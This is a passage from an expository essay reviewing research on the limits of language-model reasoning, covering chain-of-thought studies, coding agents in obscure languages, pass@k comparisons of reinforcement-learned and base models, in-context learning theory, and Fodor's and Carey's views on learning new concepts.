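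Zhao and colleagues found that their models got everything right on combinations of operations from the training data. They then trained models on every combination except the second operation applied twice, and tested them on that one. These models wrote the intermediate reasoning correctly but gave the right final answer only 0.01 percent of the time. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or removed letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a mirage produced by patterns in the training data.

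The models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up about 0.015 percent of the data in a further round of training. Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much a model's error can rise as test data become less like training data. But this bound doesn't show that a model must fail on unfamiliar data, so the case that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage depends on the experiments.

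Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects to drawing broad conclusions from the paper's results. He is criticizing the first version, in which the model had about 600,000 parameters, which he thinks is too few for reasoning. He also thinks that applying operations in a fixed order is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or go back and correct a mistake. He adds that people reason badly outside their own fields, and that the paper doesn't compare the model with them.

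The revised paper partly answers the objection about size. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and reports similar trends in existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters after further training on the letter problems. The lack of choice is a more serious problem, because much of the value of deliberation comes from trying something else when an approach fails. The training data were also extremely uniform. Training on three pairings of two operations does little to favor learning "apply each operation in turn" over learning three separate patterns. Zhao and colleagues caution that their artificial setting may not reflect the complexity of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies can measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data.

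Researchers still disagreed in the summer of 2026. Everyone interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) accepted that failures of smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that models perform "approximate retrieval", with the chain of thought working like mumbling to jog one's memory. His lab found that replacing correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed some well-known earlier failures as the result of a training quirk in now-obsolete models.

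If Kambhampati is right, checking the written steps could be less useful than the 20-step example suggests, because those steps may not be what produces the answer. He also attributes part of reasoning systems' success to ordinary software that guides and verifies their output. This checking doesn't depend on whether the chain of thought is faithful.

### Writing programs in unfamiliar languages

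Two studies from 2026 show how much difference a checker can make. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked models to solve 80 short programming problems, which the best models could all solve in Python, in five obscure languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and change their contents. On the code-sharing site GitHub, they counted 2,028 projects tagged with Brainfuck and 684,596 tagged with Python. The prompt included full documentation, so it contained everything a reasoner with unlimited computing power would need. Even so, no model solved more than about 11 percent of the problems in any of the obscure languages.

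Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems in four of the languages to agents that could edit files and run code. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at a high setting for reasoning effort, changed dramatically:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Answer once, using the documentation | 2 |
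| Revise its program over up to five rounds of feedback | 5 |
| Run code without limit, but write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Run code without limit and use other programs to generate Brainfuck | 79 |

The two studies also differed in other ways, such as letting the agents keep their files from one problem to the next, so they could reuse what had worked. But the last two rows come from the same study, where the extra 50 problems came from a change of method. The strongest agents wrote Python programs that produced Brainfuck code, which let them name memory cells and reuse working routines. Nobody had suggested this to them. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test.

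Checks and a large budget weren't enough for weaker agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 4 of the Brainfuck problems, and running more code barely helped. A written description of the successful strategy made little difference to any of the three weaker agents that received it. A small library of helper code raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku only from 4 to 7. Sharma and colleagues conclude that extra resources strengthen a useful strategy without creating one.

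A defender of the four-step argument can point out that the successful agents turned an unfamiliar problem into a Python problem, and that they knew Python from training. In that sense, they were confined to combining existing concepts. But GPT-5.4 could still write long programs that it would almost never have produced in a single attempt.

### When an unlikely answer is still within reach

A model can reach an answer that is very improbable as a whole if it can divide the answer into parts that are each reasonably probable. There must also be a way to recognise correct parts, and the total number of tries must stay within the limit. Reinforcement learning may make the parts more probable, and a new definition may shorten the search by combining several steps into one.

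The lamp watcher could find the lift rule this way. If the building has 1,000 sensors, the watcher could compare the lamp with each of them in turn. It would reach the lift sensor within 1,000 comparisons, even if it considered that sensor the least likely.

Now suppose the lamp turns green whenever an odd number of ten particular sensors have fired, and each sensor fires half the time, independently of the others. No single sensor or group of nine shows any connection with the lamp. There are about 10^23 ways to choose ten sensors out of 1,000, so a watcher would probably never find the rule by trying one group at a time. But if it suspected a parity rule and knew the algebraic method, it could work out the ten sensors from little more than 1,000 flashes.

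## Does reinforcement learning find solutions the base model could not?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, software checks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. An unlikely answer found by sampling therefore becomes easier to find again, whereas a model with frozen weights would have to repeat the search. Nobody shows the model a solution, so whatever it learns has to start from something it sampled itself.

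Reinforcement learning is therefore a useful measure of how far a search guided by a learned prior can get. If thousands of rounds of sampling and reward can't take a model past what its base model could already do, a few minutes of deliberation probably can't either. This evidence is indirect because reinforcement learning, unlike deliberation, changes the model's weights. The software that checks answers during training also provides information that a deployed model may not have.

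### Why hopeless problems teach nothing

A widely used algorithm called GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem. Answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates the answer's advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero). Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

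Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from may therefore have no effect on it. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, less than 1 percent of its groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer.

### With enough attempts, base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The six problem sets ranged from school word problems to AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. They also tested programming and questions about images. For some problems, they drew as many as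 1,024 answers.

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

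Two made-up problems show how training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and the other 2 percent. Training raises the first figure to 90 percent but lowers the second to 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 percent, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100 percent to 51 percent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that actual losses occur on problems like the second, which the base model can solve only with repeated attempts, and that training commits the model to one way of answering them and drops others that sometimes worked.

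Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. On AIME, the trained models solved almost no problems that their base models missed. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for far longer would eventually overtake its base model.

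Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every value of k. So a network of that size could learn to solve more problems, but it had not found the solutions through its own sampling.

### Were the base models guessing?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses from that range, someone would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right answer at least once, so a high pass@1024 on such problems doesn't prove that a model can reason its way to the answers.

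In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained further with reinforcement learning, and had a smaller AI model judge each chain of thought several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every value of k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

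Rewarding correct answers can improve a model's reasoning even if nobody checks that reasoning. Suppose a model writes 100 chains of reasoning, of which 10 are sound. Nine of the sound chains reach the right answer, and 18 of the 90 flawed chains reach it by luck. A third of the 27 rewarded chains are sound, compared with a tenth of all chains, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This works only if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

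Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where guessing hardly ever works because a program has to pass a series of tests. But six problems is a very small sample, and Wen and colleagues' AI judge makes mistakes. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' success on AIME, but it can't explain the programming results.

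### Problems that a model missed a thousand times

Another approach is to test trained models only on problems that their starting models failed. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, collected 181 high-school competition problems that at least one of their small open models missed in 1,024 attempts. Stronger models could solve them. The researchers then gave models with further training 1,024 attempts at the problems their own starting models had missed:

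| Trained model | Method | Problems the starting model missed | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

Skywork-OR1's training encouraged more varied answers, which may be why it did better than the other three. The comparison with distillation is rough because the starting models and training differed. Some of the smaller gains could also be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 tries on average has a 60 percent chance of failing to solve it in 1,024 attempts and a 40 percent chance of solving it in the next 1,024, with no training in between.

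ProRL's developers ran reinforcement learning for unusually long and reported that it extended what a model could solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, giving the models thousands of attempts at most questions. Version 2 of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model missed, but missed 175 that the starting model solved. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, version 1 solved 96 percent on a single attempt and the starting model solved 12 percent, but both solved 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, version 1 was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that it had become better at coordinating steps it could already do, or at writing answers in the required format.

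A small number of teacher solutions can change the result. Cai and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and average pass@256 fell by half a percentage point. They then ran three rounds in which they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and went back to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models. Cai and colleagues think the teacher's solutions helped the models solve some previously hopeless problems often enough for rewards to work.

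### Agents that look things up

In most of these tests, the model answers questions without outside help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that could also search a small set of documents, and varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each attempt. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality.

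With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. A third copy, trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training problems, solved 73. On a single attempt, the reinforcement learning model was slightly behind the base model, at 33.5 percent to 36.3 percent. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do.

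The gain over the base model is weak evidence, because it is only five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the same model gained three and lost three. The experiment also used only one model, with 7 billion parameters. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which the trained model uses the base model's more successful strategies more often.

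### Combining skills the model already has

In artificial tasks, researchers can control which skills a model has before reinforcement learning starts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model several functions that transform strings of text, but not how to apply one to the output of another. Reinforcement learning taught it to do this, and it could then chain more functions than it had seen in training. The ability also carried over to a different task whose basic skills the model already had. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

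Other experiments did not find this. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning took a model from solving chains of two algebra problems to solving chains of three to five, but only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it had the individual skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, their accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

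Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation for the disagreement. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applied in that order, they turn 70412 into 04127 and then 34127. The models performed each operation almost perfectly. Before reinforcement learning, some copies also saw 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the two. The table gives the percentage of new mixed problems that each model solved on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

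| Mixed examples seen | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| 300 | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

With no mixed examples, all three models failed every test problem in 64 attempts, yet Gemma went on to learn the task. According to the training logs, Gemma could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those few successes were enough to start from. In many cases, training also raised pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. For Qwen2.5 with 300 examples, it rose from 53 to 97 percent. So reinforcement learning made far more problems solvable with the same number of attempts, but it needed some initial successes.

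Reinforcement learning can make progress in stages. Suppose a problem requires four transitions between known skills, and a model gets each one right 5 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 160,000 tries. But it will solve a problem with only two transitions about once in 400 tries, often enough for training to reward some successes. If practice on two-transition problems raises its success rate on each transition to 90 percent, the model will solve the four-transition problem about 66 percent of the time, even though it has never seen a solution to a problem that long.

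This may be why Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found larger gains than Yue and colleagues did. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, they trained a small transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had learned from. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped only at first.

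### Tiny probabilities and zero

A language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so it has some chance of writing any text, including a correct solution to almost any problem. In this strict sense, reinforcement learning can never add a solution that the base model could not have produced, but the same would be true of a model that typed at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually succeed, and they base their argument on numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

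Whether a solution's probability is exactly zero can also depend on the sampling software. Yue et al. and Wu et al. used a common setting that limits sampling to the most likely next tokens, just enough to make up 95 percent of the probability. If a solution needs a token outside that group, the software will never produce that solution, even though the model gives it some probability.

No finite number of failures can show that a probability is zero. After 1,024 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Gemma's failures on the test problems looked just like those of the two Qwen models, but only Gemma later learned the task.

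These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the argument's first premise, which concerns what a model can represent. They test reachability, and they partly support the second premise. The base model's prior strongly affects which solutions reinforcement learning finds, and a few examples from outside can achieve what extensive sampling did not. But the limit isn't fixed at the base model's pass@k, because each success can make harder problems reachable. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how far the much larger training runs at leading companies can go.

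A high pass@k also has little practical use unless something can pick out the correct answer. Software can easily check 2,048 attempts at a graph-colouring puzzle, but on a question with no such check, the success rate on a single attempt matters much more.

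## Is learning from a prompt more than choosing among tasks seen in training?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but examples in a prompt can change its behaviour while the weights stay the same. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) give the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a language model will complete with 12. In nearly all of its training text, 11 would have followed "8 + 3 =".

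The model seems to have learned a new rule, which is to add the numbers and then add one, but it may have seen similar puzzles in training and used the examples only to identify the kind of puzzle. If all learning from prompts works that way, the four-step argument describes it well, because the prompt only selects among tasks the model learned in training.

### Working out which task this is

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed this selection account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They start from the idea that a document usually keeps to one pattern. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of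 document it is reading. The same skill helps it recognise the pattern in a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", so it answers "Polish".

On this account, the model's prediction is an average over the tasks it met in training:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_t P(answer | t, prompt) P(t | prompt)

The first factor is the probability of the answer if the task is t. The second is the posterior probability of t, meaning its probability given the prompt.

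Suppose a model has learned only two tasks, ordinary addition with a prior of 99.9 percent and "add one more" with a prior of 0.1 percent, and that texts about ordinary addition give an answer that is one too high once in a thousand sums. Before any examples, the model gives 12 a probability of about 0.2 percent as the answer to 8 + 3. After the example "1 + 3 = 5", the two tasks are about equally likely, so the probability of 12 is about 50 percent. After a second example, "7 + 12 = 20", that probability rises to 99.9 percent.

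Real prompts don't look much like training documents. They can jump from "German" at the end of one example to "Mahatma Gandhi" at the start of the next, which a biography wouldn't do. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still identifies the right task if each example provides enough evidence to outweigh the confusion caused by these jumps. The proof assumes that the training documents come from a simple kind of random process and that the right task was in the training data.

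They also tested prompts with patterns that were absent from training. They trained small transformers on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five patterns. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt when the examples followed one of the five patterns, but the models failed to learn a new pattern from the prompt.

Larger language models also seem to weigh examples against a prior. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models with 8 to 32 billion parameters worked examples that ended in wrong answers. Four or five examples made little difference. With 40, accuracy on school mathematics and on questions about dates fell by nearly half. On a task with two possible answers, the models began to give the opposite of the right one. This is roughly what the formula predicts when the prior is strong and the evidence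 accumulates.

But the match with Bayesian inference is not exact. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must satisfy when the order of the examples doesn't matter. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner gives the next coin toss a 60 percent chance of heads. Seeing the result may raise or lower its prediction for the following toss, but the average of its possible predictions, weighted by how likely each is, must still be 60 percent.

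### What happens with thousands of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can go beyond its list of training tasks. Each task had eight hidden numbers. The model was given up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output, and had to predict the output for new inputs. To produce each output, the researchers multiplied each input by its corresponding hidden number, summed the results and added some noise. They varied the number of different tasks in training while keeping the total amount of training the same.

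They compared the model with two ideal predictors. One averages over only the training tasks, which is what the selection account says the model does. The other, ridge regression, assumes that the hidden numbers can take any value but are more likely to be near zero.

Suppose each task has only one hidden number, a multiplier that was either 1 or 5 in training, and the prompt gives 2 for 1, 4 for 2 and 6 for 3. The first predictor becomes almost certain that the multiplier is 1, the closer of its two options. With the amount of noise that Raventós and colleagues used, ridge regression estimates that it is about 1.96.

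With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor limited to those tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the limited predictor. Above that threshold, more training brought it closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as any predictor could.

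This is surprising because training rewarded the model only for its predictions on training tasks, and a predictor that had memorised them all would have scored better. With 32,768 tasks, the model saw each one about 3,900 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. Imprecise memory doesn't explain the result either. Raventós and colleagues built a predictor that stored a blurred version of every training task, and the transformer still beat it on new tasks.

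The paper concludes that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. The model may still have been doing Bayesian inference, because ridge regression is Bayesian inference with a broader prior. Training still gave the model its hypothesis space, which contained infinitely many tasks that were not in the training data, though all were of the same general kind. The experiment didn't test whether a model trained only on tasks of that kind could learn a different type of formula from its prompt.

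The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks became more complex, from roughly 16,000 tasks for eight hidden numbers to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially. Takanami and Pehlevan's threshold for step-by-step reasoning also grows in proportion to the number of hidden numbers, but it is far lower. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large language model's training text, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures which side of a threshold such a model is on.

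### Nine puzzles in arbitrary symbols

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested existing language models on tasks they were unlikely to recognise. Four models, including GPT-4o, each made 1.89 million predictions on nine tasks. One task was to decide whether a string contained "abcabb", and another was to decide whether a series of moves led through a maze. The data used as little ordinary language as possible, and prompts contained up to 100 examples.

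Under de Wynter's strict definition of learning, a learner's error must stay low even when the test cases come from a different distribution than the examples. The models partly met this standard. Accuracy generally rose with more examples and often peaked at 50 to 100. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models eventually did almost as well as with real instructions, so they must have been working out the task from the examples.

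But the models learned some tasks much better than others. With the best type of prompt, they averaged 94 percent on finding "abcabb" and only 63 percent on the maze, where guessing would get about half the answers right. Accuracy also fell as the test cases became less like the examples, and it fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, even though these gave the best results on four of the nine tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning does count as learning but is not robust.

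De Wynter also trained several conventional learning methods on 2,000 examples for each of five of the tasks, and they too did worse on unfamiliar test cases on every task except parity. Brittleness therefore doesn't show that a system is only choosing among tasks seen in training. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expected to do better but still to struggle with shifts in the data and with complex tasks.

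### Does relying on a prior make the learning shallow?

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that language models extrapolate from priors acquired in training, and that the prompt determines which priors they use. This is a middle position between two popular views, that models merely repeat likely text and that they reason much as people do. For example, a model can sort film reviews correctly even if the prompt swaps the labels "positive" and "negative" or replaces them with "Foo" and "Bar". The model can't be repeating memorised answers, but it may be applying new labels to a distinction it learned in training.

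Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite, as evidence of limits, a test in which GPT-4 had to plan how to rearrange coloured blocks. It solved up to about 36 percent of the problems. When the researchers who ran the test replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words but kept the structure of the problems the same, it solved at most 2 percent. Models also do worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues infer that what models can do is predictable and controllable, and that in-context learning can't produce advanced reasoning that a user hasn't already demonstrated.

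These failures show that the models tested relied heavily on familiar wording. They don't establish a general limit, though, and later systems have done much better on unfamiliar material. For instance, GPT-5.4 got near-perfect results in Brainfuck using a strategy that nobody had shown it.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also point out that every leading theory of in-context learning gives a role to priors from training. That is true, but the no-free-lunch theorems imply that any successful learner needs a bias of this kind. The transformers trained on 64 and 32,768 regression tasks relied equally on a prior, but only the second could solve new tasks. How much a model can learn from a prompt depends on how broad its prior is.

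### A grid made of familiar words

Most of this evidence comes from models' answers, but researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it has built anything new from its prompt. A transformer represents words as lists of numbers, and these lists tend to be similar for words with related meanings.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave familiar words new relations by placing 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then moved at random from each word to one of its neighbours and gave the resulting sequence to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They did not mention the grid in the prompt. To continue the sequence correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

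As the walk got longer, the model's internal representations rearranged themselves. When Park and colleagues plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most, the words formed a grid. To measure the match, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the representation of word i and the sum covers all pairs of neighbours. Suppose three words should form a line, A–B–C, and each representation is a single number. If A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If B and C change places, it is 4 + 1 = 5. In the experiment, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly, which suggests that the model built the map first and then used it to predict.

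Old meanings sometimes persisted. Park and colleagues also arranged the days of the week in a ring, in a scrambled order. The strongest directions in the model's representations still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in weaker ones. The model still followed the new order when the prompt was long enough.

A model could make some correct predictions just by copying. If "sand" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, it is a safe guess after "apple" now. But Park and colleagues found that simple copying would have produced a different learning curve. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) tested the copying explanation more directly, with prompts that mixed walks on two graphs. The model represented both graphs at once, in separate directions, and its predictions changed when the researchers altered these internal signals. They think that models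 copy recent transitions and infer the overall structure in parallel.

### Asking for two steps down

A model that has a map of the grid should be able to answer other questions about the grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). They tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

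The first experiment changed the task only slightly. In one condition, the model's own response began with the walk, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to name the next word in a new response, with only a short stretch of other text in between. The models reliably named a neighbour in the first condition but struggled in the second, even though their internal maps were equally good in both.

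In the second experiment, the model had a new task. After the walk, it saw several pairs of words related by a simple rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and had to apply the rule to another word. The best accuracy was about 40 percent, on the smaller grid, and most results were lower. For a rule that moved only one place on a grid, randomly picking a neighbour seen in the walk would have been right about a third of the time.

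When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of a walk, some models scored above 75 percent on the smaller grid, so the rule itself was not the main problem. Lepori and colleagues also found that the map faded when words from the walk reappeared in the example pairs. They call such representations "inert" because they are present in the model but do not help with the task.

The third experiment used reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and walks of 1,500 words. These models had some success with lines but did very poorly on grids. A short program could have reconstructed the grid from the prompt, because a grid of 25 words has only 40 links and the walk crossed each one more than 35 times on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash could often identify the layout as a grid of a certain size, and both applied the rule almost perfectly when given the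 coordinates. So their main difficulty was working out where each word belonged, or using that knowledge. Giving the models the size of the grid improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when the researchers cut its chain of thought short, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did better with no chain of thought. These were leading models in 2025, and the experiment doesn't show how their stronger successors would do.

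### Having a map and being able to use it

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) shows that solved examples in a prompt can help a model use a map it otherwise leaves unused. The researchers put up to 32 solved problems before the question. Each problem had its own walk, with the words in different places, so it gave no information about their positions in the final grid. Accuracy still rose in nine models from seven families. It also rose when the solved problems used a different shape of graph.

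The solved problems did not improve the maps. Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple detector to identify from the model's representations which words were neighbours, and it worked equally well with and without the solved problems. The solved problems did change where the model stored the map among its internal directions and how much the map affected the answer. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer more when the prompt contained solved problems. The researchers say that this explains only part of the improvement, since solved problems can also teach shortcuts such as ruling out some of the candidate words.

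A model can therefore represent something correctly without being able to reason reliably about it. The argument's first premise concerns only what a reasoner can represent, but these models often failed to answer simple questions about a layout they had represented correctly. Similarly, a model might learn the structure of a new subject from a textbook in its prompt and still fail the exercises. The weights alone don't determine whether it will fail, because these models answered better, with the same weights, after being shown a few solved problems about other grids.

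The Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the coordinates were in the prompt, so a model that could work out the map's coordinates might also do better if it wrote them in its chain of thought. It would then be reasoning about a layout that appeared nowhere in its training data, though still using the ideas of rows, columns and steps that it learned there.

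## Can recombining old concepts produce a new one?

A language model that maps a new grid using rows and columns is rearranging old ideas, like the lamp watcher who thinks of a lift as a heavy moving box. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for fifty years about whether people ever do more than rearrange old ideas.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor started the debate in the 1970s by arguing that nobody can learn a truly new concept. He gave a short version of the argument at a symposium recorded in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005):

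1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them.
2. To form the right hypothesis, a learner has to think about whatever the concept refers to.
3. Anyone who can think about that already has the concept.
4. So nobody can learn a concept they don't already have.

For example, someone who learns the concept "bachelor" has to test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men. But anyone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept, and has only learned which word names it.

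Fodor's original version was weaker. It allowed people to learn concepts they could build from simpler ones, but he thought most everyday concepts, such as "carburettor", cannot be built this way. Neither version implies that people are born with all their concepts. Fodor thought experience might produce some of them through a process other than learning, much as a young bird imprints on its mother.

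In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) point out that Fodor's argument applies to neural networks too. A network's design determines which weights are possible, and training only chooses among them. If Fodor is right, gradient descent never produces a new concept either, so his argument can't show that training discovers concepts that deliberation could not.

### Words that come before their meanings

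The psychologist Susan Carey thinks that people do acquire new concepts, and that they often start with a word or symbol they don't yet understand. Her main example in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) is counting. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four" just as they would "a, b, c, d". The words are placeholders, and the child knows only their order. Over the next year or so, the child learns to match these words to sets of one, two, three and four things. Then the child notices that each step along the list goes with adding one more thing to the set. From then on, the child understands "seven" too, although they never defined it in terms of earlier concepts.

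Carey's other main example is density. Many children have a single concept of heaviness that mixes up weight and density, and they say that a grain of rice weighs nothing. If a teacher tells them that density is weight divided by volume, the formula means little to them. In one curriculum, they draw dots in boxes, where the boxes stand for volume, the dots for weight, and the dots per box for density. They also have to explain how fifty grains of rice can weigh something if one grain weighs nothing. By using the formula and the drawings together, children gradually separate weight from density.

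*On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) rejects the premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. For example, an animal that falls ill after eating a new food may avoid that food from then on without having compared possible explanations for the illness.

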